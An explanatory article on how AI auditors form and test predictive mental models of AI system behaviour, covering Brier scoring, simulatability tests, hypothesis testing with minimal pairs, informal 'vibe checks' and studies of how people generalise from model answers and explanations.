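# How auditors form accurate mental models of AI system behaviour across versions and contexts

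## What is an auditor's mental model of an AI system, and when is it accurate?

An auditor examines how an AI system behaves, whether for the company that built it, a regulator or an independent organisation, and has to draw conclusions about far more situations than anyone can test. For example, an auditor might read 400 answers from an AI assistant on an airline's website, find none that promises a refund against the airline's rules, and then have to predict what will happen over the next five million conversations. If the assistant makes such a promise once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 400 will contain no example about 96% of the time, and the airline will still face about 500 wrongful promises. Customers will also write in other languages, lose their temper and paste in whole emails, and within months they may be talking to a newer model under the same name.

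The auditor answers using expectations about the assistant, which come from the 400 answers, documents and experience with similar systems. Psychologists call such a set of expectations a mental model.

### Mental models in psychology and design

In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thought predicts events in three steps. A person translates an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. This lets an engineer work out whether a bridge will carry a train before building the bridge. Craik's main example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds oscillations whose sum follows the height of the tide. He also noted that a working model is a kind of analogy, and must break down somewhere because it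 differs from the process it imitates.

More than 25 years later, a separate theory, largely the work of the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, began from how people understand what they hear and read. According to *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024), people build small models of the situations a description allows and infer what holds in all of them. The theory predicts certain mistakes. In one experiment, participants learned that one of two things was true: Jane was kneeling by the fire and watching television, or Mark was standing at the window and looking into the garden. They also learned that Jane was kneeling by the fire. Most concluded that she was watching television, but this does not follow. The statement about Mark may be the true one, and Jane could then be kneeling without watching television. Nearly everyone makes such inferences with great confidence,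 which is a good reason to score an auditor's predictions instead of asking how sure the auditor feels.

Donald Norman, who brought the idea into design, watched people use pocket calculators. In his 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, he distinguished the target system, the conceptual model (the accurate and complete account that a designer or teacher invents), and the mental model that a user actually has. He found that users' models were incomplete and unstable, with no firm boundaries between similar devices. His subjects pressed CLEAR several times on every calculator, even those that didn't need it, because using one rule for all of them meant they didn't have to remember which was which. An auditor who examines four releases of the same assistant in a year can easily carry a rule from one release to the next in the same way. In Norman's account, the purpose of a mental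 model is to let a person understand and anticipate what the system does, and it need not be technically correct.

### What the auditor has to predict

The behaviour of an AI system can be written as a conditional distribution:

P(output | input, context, version)

An auditor's mental model of an AI system is an estimate of how likely the system is to produce each possible output, given the user's input, the context and the version. The model deals in probabilities because a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. Context is everything around the input that can change the response, including the operator's instructions, the available tools, the earlier conversation and the user. A version is one fixed state of a model or system. The estimate is usually coarse. The auditor sorts outputs into kinds, such as "promises a forbidden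 refund", and estimates how likely each kind is, without trying to predict the exact wording.

To estimate the total across the five million conversations, the auditor also needs to know how often each situation comes up. The overall rate of a behaviour is the average of its probabilities in every combination of input and context, weighted by the share of conversations in which each combination occurs. Suppose the assistant promises forbidden refunds to 2% of angry customers and to 0.01% of the others. If 1% of customers are angry, the overall rate is about 0.03%. If 10% are angry, it is about 0.21%, seven times as high. An auditor who knows exactly how the assistant treats each group can therefore still be badly wrong about the total if they misjudge how many customers are angry.

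The distribution also depends on whether the auditor examines a model or a system. A model is a trained network, a large set of numbers called weights that turns a text into probabilities for what comes next. Users interact with an AI system, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and settings. If the airline adds a filter that blocks the word "refund", its customers will see different behaviour even though the model is the same. The developer can also replace the model without changing the name. Someone who tests the model alone through a programming interface has not tested the system the airline's customers use, and needs a separate argument to show that the results apply to it.

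Auditors also differ in what they are allowed to examine. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can examine the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes an input. Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data and conversations with staff. An auditor may have any combination of these, but more access does not automatically give a better mental model. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that a model's raw weights are by definition a perfectly faithful account of how it reaches its outputs, yet people can hardly use them to predict its answers.

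### Accuracy as predictive success

If a mental model exists to anticipate behaviour, its accuracy depends on how well the auditor's predictions match what the system does. An accurate auditor gives higher probabilities to things the system does than to things it doesn't. The probabilities should also be calibrated, so that about 80% of the events given an 80% probability happen. The predictions should also cover the situations that matter, because an auditor may predict the system's behaviour well in English conversations and have no idea what it does in Polish.

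The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, measures the first two of these qualities together. For each event, take the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), square it, and average over all events. Zero is perfect and lower is better. Suppose that the airline's auditor makes three forecasts and that only the first event happens:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error when always guessing 1/3 |
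|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to reveal another passenger's booking | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Promises a forbidden refund after a sad story | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Changes language when the customer does | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The auditor scores better than the constant guess, although the forecast about languages accounts for most of the auditor's error. The constant guess is perfectly calibrated here, since one of the three events happened, but it scores worse because it doesn't distinguish that event from the other two. Three events are too few to judge the auditor's own calibration, which would take at least dozens of forecasts.

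If a behaviour has true probability p and the auditor forecasts q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when the auditor forecasts the true probability, so exaggerating or hedging cannot improve the expected score. The second term comes from the system's randomness, and no auditor can remove it. For a behaviour that appears in half of all runs, this term is 0.25, so even an auditor who knew the true probability would score worse than the constant guess did in the table. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who predict the same events.

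A low average score is weak evidence that a person can predict rare harms unless the test contains enough of them. Someone who assigns zero probability to a forbidden refund in every conversation will score 0.0001, which is close to perfect, and miss all 500 cases.

The Brier score also does not measure coverage, because it counts only the events for which somebody made a forecast. Chen and colleagues account for missing predictions by treating a person's mental model as a function that assigns each new input either an expected output or the verdict "cannot infer". They then calculate precision and generality over the inputs that have an expected output. Precision is the fraction of these inputs for which the expected output matches the real one. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the inputs, so it rises as they become more varied. The rule "humans do not consume meat"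 applies to a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it has higher generality, whether or not it accurately predicts the AI model's outputs.

People can find it hard to tell which cases their own mental model covers. Chen and colleagues describe an AI model that explains why a monkey would not outlive a human by comparing their average lifespans. Annotators disagreed about whether this explanation tells the reader how the AI model will answer a question about turtles and sharks. Some thought it did because the same method applies, while others thought it didn't because the explanation gives no lifespan for either animal.

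### Forward and counterfactual simulatability

Researchers who study explanations of AI call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses two tests of simulatability from earlier work by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. In a forward test of the airline's assistant, the auditor would read a new customer message and predict the reply. In a counterfactual test, the auditor would read a message and its reply, then predict whether the reply would change if the customer also mentioned travelling with a baby. The counterfactual test is closer to the auditor's problem,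 since the 400 answers may all share some feature on which the assistant's behaviour depends.

A raw score on such a test can be misleading. If an assistant answers 95% of questions correctly, a person who knows the airline's rules but has never seen the assistant can predict 95% of its answers by always giving the correct answer. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs. They measured each person's accuracy before and after the explanations, and credited the explanations only with the gain. In the forward test, they explained only examples that were not test items, because an explanation can reveal the model's output. They also required a prediction for every input, so that nobody could raise their score by skipping the hard ones.

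The same problem arises when a language model replaces the human predictor. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave such predictors only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, with no examples of the target's behaviour. On several datasets, the predictors still matched more than 70% of the target's outputs, whereas always giving the correct label would have matched 50%. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly. Poché and colleagues suspect, but do not claim to have proved, that the predictors were mostly solving the task themselves, and they tested only fairly small models. They advise filling the test with cases in which the target makes mistakes, because a predictor that simply gives the correct answer will fail to match the target in those cases.

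### Why a fluent account can predict badly

Much of what auditors know about a system comes from descriptions by its developer, another auditor or the system itself. Chen and colleagues give an example from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. When asked whether it is hard to find a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people rarely eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it said no.

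The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but a reader learns nothing about GPT-4 by checking its claims about Morocco. In tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible people judged an explanation to be and how precisely it let them predict the model's behaviour. Similarly, in an earlier study of older kinds of explanation, Hase and Bansal found that quality ratings from a small group of students did not indicate which explanations helped them in the counterfactual test.

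Readers also fill the gaps in an account with their own knowledge. From "omnivores can use chopsticks" they will infer that the model will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. If the model does not class pigs as omnivores, it may answer no and still be consistent with its own rule. Motivation may also be a problem. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) propose that someone who has a plausible explanation will rarely look for the accurate one. They draw on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who argued that people seek an understanding good enough to get on with their work. They derive their proposal from theory and illustrate it with constructed cases, so it remains a believable conjecture about auditors.

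Explanations can still be useful, and those from more recent models do better in some tests. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that observers predict frontier models better with the models' explanations than without them. On other tasks, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, who did worse when they believed specific, confident claims that were often wrong. An auditor who receives an explanation can write down what it implies for each of a set of changed inputs, with a probability, before running the system on them.

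## How do auditors turn observed outputs into tested hypotheses?

An auditor often has no trustworthy explanation of a system and has to infer rules from its outputs. The 400 airline answers help predict the next five million only if the auditor can draw a general rule from them, such as "the assistant bends the refund rules for bereaved customers". This rule is a hypothesis, which the auditor can test on new inputs.

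### The working cycle

Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *What Did My AI Learn?*, described this work as sensemaking, a term from research on how analysts draw conclusions from large amounts of information. Their framework has four stages: a person notices an unexpected output (surprise), groups it with similar cases (schemas), proposes a rule that would account for them (hypotheses), and checks the rule against further evidence (assessment). *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the first step as collecting inputs and outputs, which suits an auditor who starts with many records and no particular surprise.

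An auditor of the airline's assistant might start by collecting answers and noticing one that promises a forbidden refund. She compares it with two other overgenerous answers and sees that all three customers had mentioned a death in the family, so she hypothesises that the assistant is too generous to bereaved customers. Then she writes messages that could disprove this. In some, the customer reports a death in a businesslike tone. In others, the customer is distraught about a cancelled wedding. If the assistant refuses the first group and gives in to the second, she revises her hypothesis, because the assistant seems to respond to distress rather than bereavement. Finally, she tests the revised hypothesis on another topic, such as lost luggage.

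Cabrera and his co-authors designed AIFinnity, a tool for analysing models that work with images and text, around their framework. They watched 10 data scientists think aloud while using it to choose an image-captioning model. The workflow reflected how the participants thought, and they discovered and checked a variety of model behaviours. This is only moderate support for the framework, because the tool led participants through the framework's stages.

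### Auditing with a language model's help

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, observed the same cycle in people who used a language model to write test inputs. An earlier tool, AdaTest, suggested tests similar to those the auditor had already saved. The new version, AdaTest++, also lets auditors describe the sentences they want in ordinary language, and shows a tree of topics with the number of passes and failures in each. Auditors can mark a result "Not sure" as well as "Pass" or "Fail", because people's idea of what counts as a failure shifts as they label more examples.

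Six researchers, each with more than seven years' experience studying the effects of algorithms on society, used a prototype to audit a sentiment classifier, a program that labels a text as positive or negative. They drew some tests from prior knowledge, such as one expert's recollection of research showing that language models handle negation badly. They also built tests from failures they observed. When the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, an expert guessed that it would fail on any sentence with a cheerful first half and a disappointing second half. Rastogi and colleagues then turned the experts' strategies into templates that less experienced auditors could fill in.

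Six practitioners from a large technology company then each used the finished tool for 30 minutes without supervision. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft Azure's commercial sentiment classifier, which also had a "neutral" label. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. On average, they saved 1.67 tests a minute, and about half were failures. Because participants were looking for failures, that proportion doesn't measure how often either system failed in ordinary use. The tool's language model wrote 80% of the failing inputs in the sentiment audit and 64% in the question-answering audit.

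Both target systems are long out of date, but how the participants found the systems' mistakes, and where they got stuck, is still instructive. At the surprise stage, people relied heavily on whatever was at hand. One had a children's maths textbook nearby and asked the bot simple maths questions, while another asked for the best restaurant in Seattle. Later, more of the surprises came from the tool's suggestions. The people auditing the sentiment classifier received a list of 13 topics at the start, such as age and body type, and hardly explored outside it.

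At the schema stage, some participants struggled to sort their saved tests into smaller groups, and some gave up after deliberating for a while. A failed test about a Catholic priest, for example, can go with other sentences about religion or with other sentences that the classifier mislabeled as negative, and each grouping suggests a different rule.

At the hypothesis stage, some participants showed confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. A participant who suspected bias against Mormons asked the tool for sentences that showed such bias. A classifier that labels a hostile sentence as negative may be working correctly, so the participant also needed neutral and friendly sentences about Mormons. Two others, who suspected that the bot could not do arithmetic, did not save the sums it got right. Without those, they could not tell from their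 records whether the bot failed on nearly every sum or only a few. Cabrera and his co-authors had seen the same tendency in their own study.

Other participants had a hunch but could not turn it into a test. One, who was trying to write neutral sentences about religion that were close to biased, said, "There is a goldmine in here somewhere." People also had trouble deciding when they had enough evidence to accept a rule and move on.

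Rastogi and colleagues did not ask participants to assess a model's overall impact, so they observed only the first three stages. Participants also had only half an hour, far less than a real audit would take, and no comparison group used the older tool. The study is therefore better evidence about how people reason during an audit than about whether AdaTest++ improves the result.

### One suspicion, tested step by step

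After using the Azure classifier for some time, one participant concluded that it would "read negativity into" explanations of socially stigmatised situations. Together, the participants obtained enough outputs to test this suspicion properly, although none of them ran the whole sequence described below.

The researchers supplied the first example of a failure, in which the classifier labelled "I am a garbage collector" as negative, although the sentence only states a job. A participant found that it also labelled "She was born with a mental illness" as negative. These two failures suggest that the classifier labels a neutral statement as negative if it describes a stigmatised situation.

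A confirming test is easy to find. The participant asked the tool for sentences about a person's criminal history, and eight of them failed. One failure was "He is on parole after serving 5 years for a felony conviction", which the classifier called negative, as the rule predicts. But the classifier may instead be responding to unpleasant words such as "garbage", "illness" and "felony", whatever the situation, and this rival rule predicts the same label. Evidence favours one rule over another only if the two rules give it different probabilities. If both give a 90% chance that the parole sentence will be labelled negative, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so neither this result nor another 80 sentences of the same kind would help auditors choose between them.

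A more informative test is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in only one feature. The classifier labelled "He was born into a wealthy family" positive, but labelled it negative when "poor" replaced "wealthy". Only the adjective changed, so it must have caused the change of label. With a chatbot, whose answers vary from run to run, the auditor would have to run each version several times. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, mention a more general form of the method, metamorphic testing, in which the tester states how a given change to the input should affect the output and then checks whether it does. The method also works for images. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, 60 people each used one of three interfaces to look for gender bias in an image-captioning model. One interface let them test single visual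 cues by masking parts of a picture.

The wealthy/poor pair doesn't show whether "poor" pushed the label down, "wealthy" pushed it up, or both. A third version with a plainer adjective, such as "large", would give a baseline. Being poor is stigmatised and "poor" is also an unpleasant word, so the pair changes two features at once and can't rule out the rival rule.

To separate the two rules, the auditor needs a stigmatised situation described without unpleasant words. One participant tested such a sentence, "She is a single mother who is working to support her children," and the classifier labelled it positive. Suppose a negative label had a 90% chance under the stigma rule and only a 20% chance under the rival. Any other label then had a 10% chance under the stigma rule and an 80% chance under the rival, so the result favours the rival by eight to one. The participant had marked this test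 "Not sure" because the correct sentiment was unclear, but the auditor can still use it, since the aim is to predict the classifier's label, whether or not that label is correct.

An auditor who likes the original rule can still keep it in two ways. One is to decide that single motherhood is not stigmatised, so the auditor should list the situations that count before running any tests. The other is to add an exception for sentences that also mention something favourable, such as the mother's work for her children. Another of the participants' sentences rules out this exception, because it describes someone who helps people in difficulty and the classifier still labelled it negative.

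| Sentence | Negative if it describes a stigmatised situation | Same, unless it also says something favourable | Same, but only if it uses a word for hardship or wrongdoing | Actual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is on parole after serving 5 years for a felony conviction. | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| He was born into a poor family. | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
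| She is a single mother who is working to support her children. | Negative | Not negative | Not negative | Positive |
| She helps people who are homeless or have mental health problems. | Negative | Not negative | Negative | Negative |

The remaining, narrower rule is that the classifier labels a neutral or favourable statement about a stigmatised situation as negative when the statement uses a word for hardship or wrongdoing. The stigma may be irrelevant. An auditor could test this with "The library keeps its books on illness upstairs", which contains such a word but describes nobody in a stigmatised situation. The rule also does not explain every mistake, since the classifier labelled a sentence about a man who was raised a Catholic and became an atheist as negative.

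The auditor built this rule to fit the four sentences in the table, so testing it requires new ones. If 20 new sentences, drawn at random from the kind the rule describes, all come out as negative, the true rate of negative results for that kind could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. The auditor can then try other topics. One participant who had seen the result for the last sentence in the table tried the topic of IT work with "He teaches programming to homeless kids." If the rule fails on a new topic, the auditor limits it to the topics where it held.

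### What informal testing catches

Most people who try out AI systems use simpler methods. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own prompts and judge the responses by their own criteria. Of 51 volunteers who answered a survey, 82% had done this, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) suggested. The volunteers came from social media and nearly all used AI daily, so these percentages do not describe users in general. When asked what benchmarks miss, they most often chose how well a model fits their own workflow and style. Other answers included how it handles ambiguous requests, whether it behaves consistently, and whether they can trust it.

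Itzhak and colleagues also analysed 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. The reviewers personalised both their tests and their standards. They chose the task, what background to supply and how much to leave unsaid, then judged qualities such as clarity, tone and how much effort a response took to read.

Researchers tested whether such choices can change the verdict by describing four kinds of programmer, including a beginner and an advanced user, and having a language model rewrite standard coding problems to suit each one. Other language models then compared pairs of answers from that user's point of view. When GPT-5.1 was compared with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B for the beginner, one model won 3% of comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the personalised ones. It won 6% when the problems were reworded without being personalised, so rewording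 alone does not explain the reversal. For the advanced user, the same model won on both the original and the personalised problems. The users were invented and the judges were AI models, so real beginners might choose differently. But the experiment shows that a ranking from standard prompts may not carry over to someone who asks in another way.

Professionals rely on informal tests too. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who worked on products that use language models. Twelve of them began their evaluations with "vibe checks". One, developing a creative writing assistant, ran similar prompts for different characters, asked herself whether each reply sounded like a real person, and scored it out of ten in a spreadsheet. Another used informal prompting to decide what to look for, then generated a larger set of responses with different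 models and settings for users to rate. A third described sessions in which users thought aloud. The technical staff saw a strange response as a bug, but the user was delighted because it did what they wanted. A benchmark would not have revealed this unless its designers had already known what users wanted.

Earlier researchers mostly treated informal manual testing, or "vibe checks", as a stopgap until better metrics arrived. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that it is a necessary adaptation to systems whose outputs vary and often have no single correct answer. Their argument is strong when the goal is discovery, since a metric can only measure what somebody has already thought of. But a vibe check cannot establish how often a behaviour occurs, because the tester picks the prompts, usually knows which model is answering, and stops when satisfied. Two testers who reach opposite verdicts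 may both be right about their own prompts, but nobody else can tell without a record of what each tried.

### Why product teams struggle to act on results

Of the 19 practitioners, 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One cause is that feedback often describes an overall impression. A young woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising, which had not occurred to the developers. They accepted her verdict but couldn't tell from it whether to change the tone, persona, reply length or order of the conversation.

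Exact scores can be just as hard to use. One practitioner said that a result of 4.6 out of ten is little help to someone who doesn't know what caused it. The fault may lie in the wording of the instructions, the model, the setting that controls randomness, or the component that retrieves documents for the model to draw on. Minimal pairs help here too. The team can keep the inputs fixed, replace one component and compare the outputs. But components interact, so a fault may appear only when two are combined. Six components with two options each give 64 combinations, and each needs repeated runs. Understandably, another practitioner sometimes found it "just easier to redo the whole thing".

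Some teams had never decided what they would do about a bad result. One interviewee asked her colleagues what they would do if their product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of how much its answers are based on the documents it retrieves. The best answer she got was that they would monitor for trends, and nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score. An auditor can ask for that decision before testing begins, when nobody has a result to defend.

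A tested rule can be useful even if nobody finds the cause or repairs the fault. Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people "behaviour descriptions", short statements of how an AI performs on a particular kind of case. One of their illustrations is a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. In their experiments, 225 participants detected fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some had an AI's help, and some also saw descriptions of where the AI did badly. The descriptions could make person and AI more accurate together, because people corrected more of the AI's mistakes and relied on it more for the other cases. The benefit depended on how obvious the mistakes already were and on whether people could supply the right answer once warned, for example by telling apart two bird species that the AI confuses.

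## How well do people predict an AI system from examples and explanations?

Descriptions of where an AI fails cover only the cases that somebody has tested. In other cases, an auditor has to predict the system's behaviour from examples of what it did or explanations of why. Researchers have measured how well people make such predictions, mostly with crowdworkers and other volunteers. Auditors could plausibly make the same mistakes, but we can't tell from these studies how often trained auditors do.

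### From one answer to the next

Suppose the airline's assistant correctly works out the compensation for a delayed flight. Many people would then also trust it to convert the sum from euros to pounds. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such inferences as a "human generalization function", which describes how a person revises their belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing it get another right or wrong.

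The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers did not name any model, so participants could not rely on its reputation. Everyone judged 15 pairs of questions from a pool of 16,347, which came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law and medicine to logic puzzles. The final dataset contains 18,972 judgements, and each of the last 492 combines answers from at least eight people.

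In a pilot with random pairs, most people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and mostly showed participants those pairs. The dataset is good for studying how people generalise, but people generalise less often than it suggests.

People's generalisations were predictable enough that BERT, given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A predictor using only whether the model's earlier answer was right did so 60% of the time. BERT predicted that people would connect related subjects, so that a wrong answer about chemistry would affect their expectations for a question about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect their expectations for arithmetic.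 It also predicted that people would be more likely to revise their belief after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). One participant's reason for expecting success was "This question is just math, it should know".

### Why a more capable model can disappoint

Vafa and his co-authors then compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. They did not ask people about each model separately. Instead, they used BERT to estimate what a person would believe after seeing one of the model's answers, and did this for 500 random pairs of questions. They scored the match as follows:

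score = average of [yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] / average of [y + α(1 − y)]

y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the estimated belief that it will answer correctly. The score rises when people expect the right answers and doubt the wrong ones. The weight α sets how much wrong answers count relative to right ones. Setting α = 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right, while α = 99 suits a user who requires at least a 99% chance. The table shows four of the eight models.

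| Model | User requires 50% | User requires 90% | User requires 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best score for the relaxed user and the worst for the cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the gap in the last column is only 0.013. At α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong. On average, people gave GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and gave Alpaca, a much weaker model, almost the same. Because the beliefs are estimated and there are only 500 pairs, the gap is weak evidence that GPT-4's failures were harder to foresee. It is better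 evidence that they were no easier to foresee, although there were fewer of them.

A hypothetical example shows how a better model can do worse in use. Model A answers all arithmetic questions correctly and nothing else. Model B answers all arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions correctly, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user quickly works out what A can do, gives it only arithmetic, and gets no wrong answers. The user then decides that B is good at mathematics in general, and gives it as many arithmetic questions as A got, plus the same number of each kind of calculus question. A third of B's answers are wrong. B still gives twice as many right answers as A, so the user is worse off only if the wrong answers do more harm than the extra right answers do good.

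Vafa and his co-authors proved a general version of this result. Suppose the better of two models correctly answers every question that the weaker one does. As long as the better model makes at least one mistake and the weaker one gets at least one question right, there is a way to choose questions for each model that makes the better one perform worse. The proof assigns the better model a question it gets wrong and the weaker model one it gets right. This shows that the reversal is possible, but not how often real users would cause it.

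The survey found real mistakes of this kind. In each case below, participants saw a correct answer and became more confident about a second question, which Llama-2 got wrong. It solved an economics problem about income and saving but failed a line of basic arithmetic. It tracked football players who swapped positions, then failed a nearly identical puzzle. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two people had done something clearly wrong, when one had stabbed a man in the heart and the other had taken away his son's games for skipping school.

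People may find it easier to predict other people than AI systems. In a small additional survey, participants judged pairs of questions about school chemistry and simple logic. They knew that the answers came from either people or AI systems, but not which. When a person had answered, participants' confidence that the second answer would be right tended to be higher when it was right. For AI systems, the connection between confidence and success was less clear. Since participants did not know who had answered, they could not have used one rule for people and another for machines. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in language models. But the survey covered only two tasks, and the human answers came from only 15 people.

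An auditor should not apply the survey's numbers to a current system, because all eight models are several generations old and people have had years to get used to chatbots since. Vafa and his co-authors recommended repeating the survey as people's beliefs change. An audit team can also use the method on itself. Each member estimates how the airline's assistant will handle a request, sees its reply to a different one, revises the estimate, and then sees how the assistant handles the first request.

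### From an explanation to the next answer

An auditor who has seen only one of a system's answers may also have the system's explanation of it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects the model's actual computation, whether people find it coherent and understandable, and whether it helps them achieve their goals. The third is the one to measure when an auditor wants to predict the system's behaviour.

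In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured how well a predictor could forecast a model's answers in a counterfactual test. They started with yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and created changed versions of them. The predictor forecast the model's answer to each changed question twice, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. They created the changed questions in seven ways. Three language models wrote some of them freely, and the rest came from controlled edits, such as replacing "all" with "some", swapping a key term for a related one, adding background facts, or changing an assumption behind the question.

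Most of the predictors were AI judges, which are language models standing in for human predictors. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge gained less partly because it was more accurate to begin with. On questions with added background facts, it was right 63% of the time without explanations, compared with 41% for the weaker judge. The weaker judge scored below the 50% expected from chance, probably because the judges could decline to predict, so some of the gain may have come from a greater willingness to guess.

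The 28 human volunteers, who had to guess every time, gained much less from explanations. They predicted GPT-4's answers, which the researchers told them were a robot's. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. They did best when a single word had changed, such as "all" to "some", correctly predicting 82% of these answers without explanations. When the edit changed an assumption behind the question, they correctly predicted 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of the volunteers' improvement may have come from thinking about the same questions twice.

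Volunteers' written reasons suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils. A volunteer could apply the eligibility condition directly to a question about whether lunch is guaranteed. Other explanations misled people with a convincing detail. One volunteer read that postal workers have a safer job than some others and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, but the comparison wasn't enough to predict GPT-4's answer.

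How much an explanation helps also depends on its form. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had an AI judge, GPT-5-mini, predict how three small models would answer questions about short passages. The judge saw the passage, one question with the model's answer, and a new question about the same passage. The researchers counted how often its prediction exactly matched the model's answer over 1,204 pairs of questions, both when the judge had an explanation and when it did not.

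| What the judge also received | Gain in exact matches across the three models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| A justification that the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
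| The influential evidence, which another model rewrote as a fluent sentence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Justifications written after the fact helped far less than reasoning, and fluent rewriting added almost nothing. But in the yes-or-no experiment, the same researchers had found hardly any difference between reasoning and later justifications, so this ranking may not hold for other tasks. Most of the gain from reasoning came from information that helps to predict any model, such as what the passage does and does not contain. When the judge received Llama-3's reasoning, its predictions of Llama-3's own answers improved by 24.0 points, and its predictions of the other models' answers improved by 18.2 points, about three quarters as much. An auditor can run the same check by replacing the target's explanation with one from another system. If predictions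 improve just as much, the auditor has learned about the task rather than the target.

These gains are also weak evidence of what a person would learn. The AI judge's yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. Results from Poché and colleagues suggest that AI judges may also ignore the explanation and solve the task themselves. Telling the judges to imitate the target didn't solve this problem and generally made their predictions worse. The researchers then hid the names of the possible answers, a method from earlier research. A judge that has to predict whether a target will label a biography "Class 0" or "Class 1" can't rely on its own idea of what a surgeon is.

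This created a new shortcut. The researchers added a decoy explanation that only revealed which profession each label stood for. Judges scored higher with it than with any of the genuine concept-based explanations tested, although it contained no information about when the target makes mistakes. The researchers recommend including such a decoy in every test of this kind and using several different judges. An auditor who wants to know whether an explanation helps people still has to test it on people.

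### Telling people where an AI fails

In the behaviour-description experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, each participant classified 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or birds with no AI, with an AI alone, or with an AI and descriptions of its behaviour. Each task had 25 people in each of these three groups before the researchers excluded 16 people for inattention or very low scores. The AI was simulated, which let the researchers control its mistakes. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five in one difficult category, and one of five in another. The descriptions covered the ten items in the two difficult categories.

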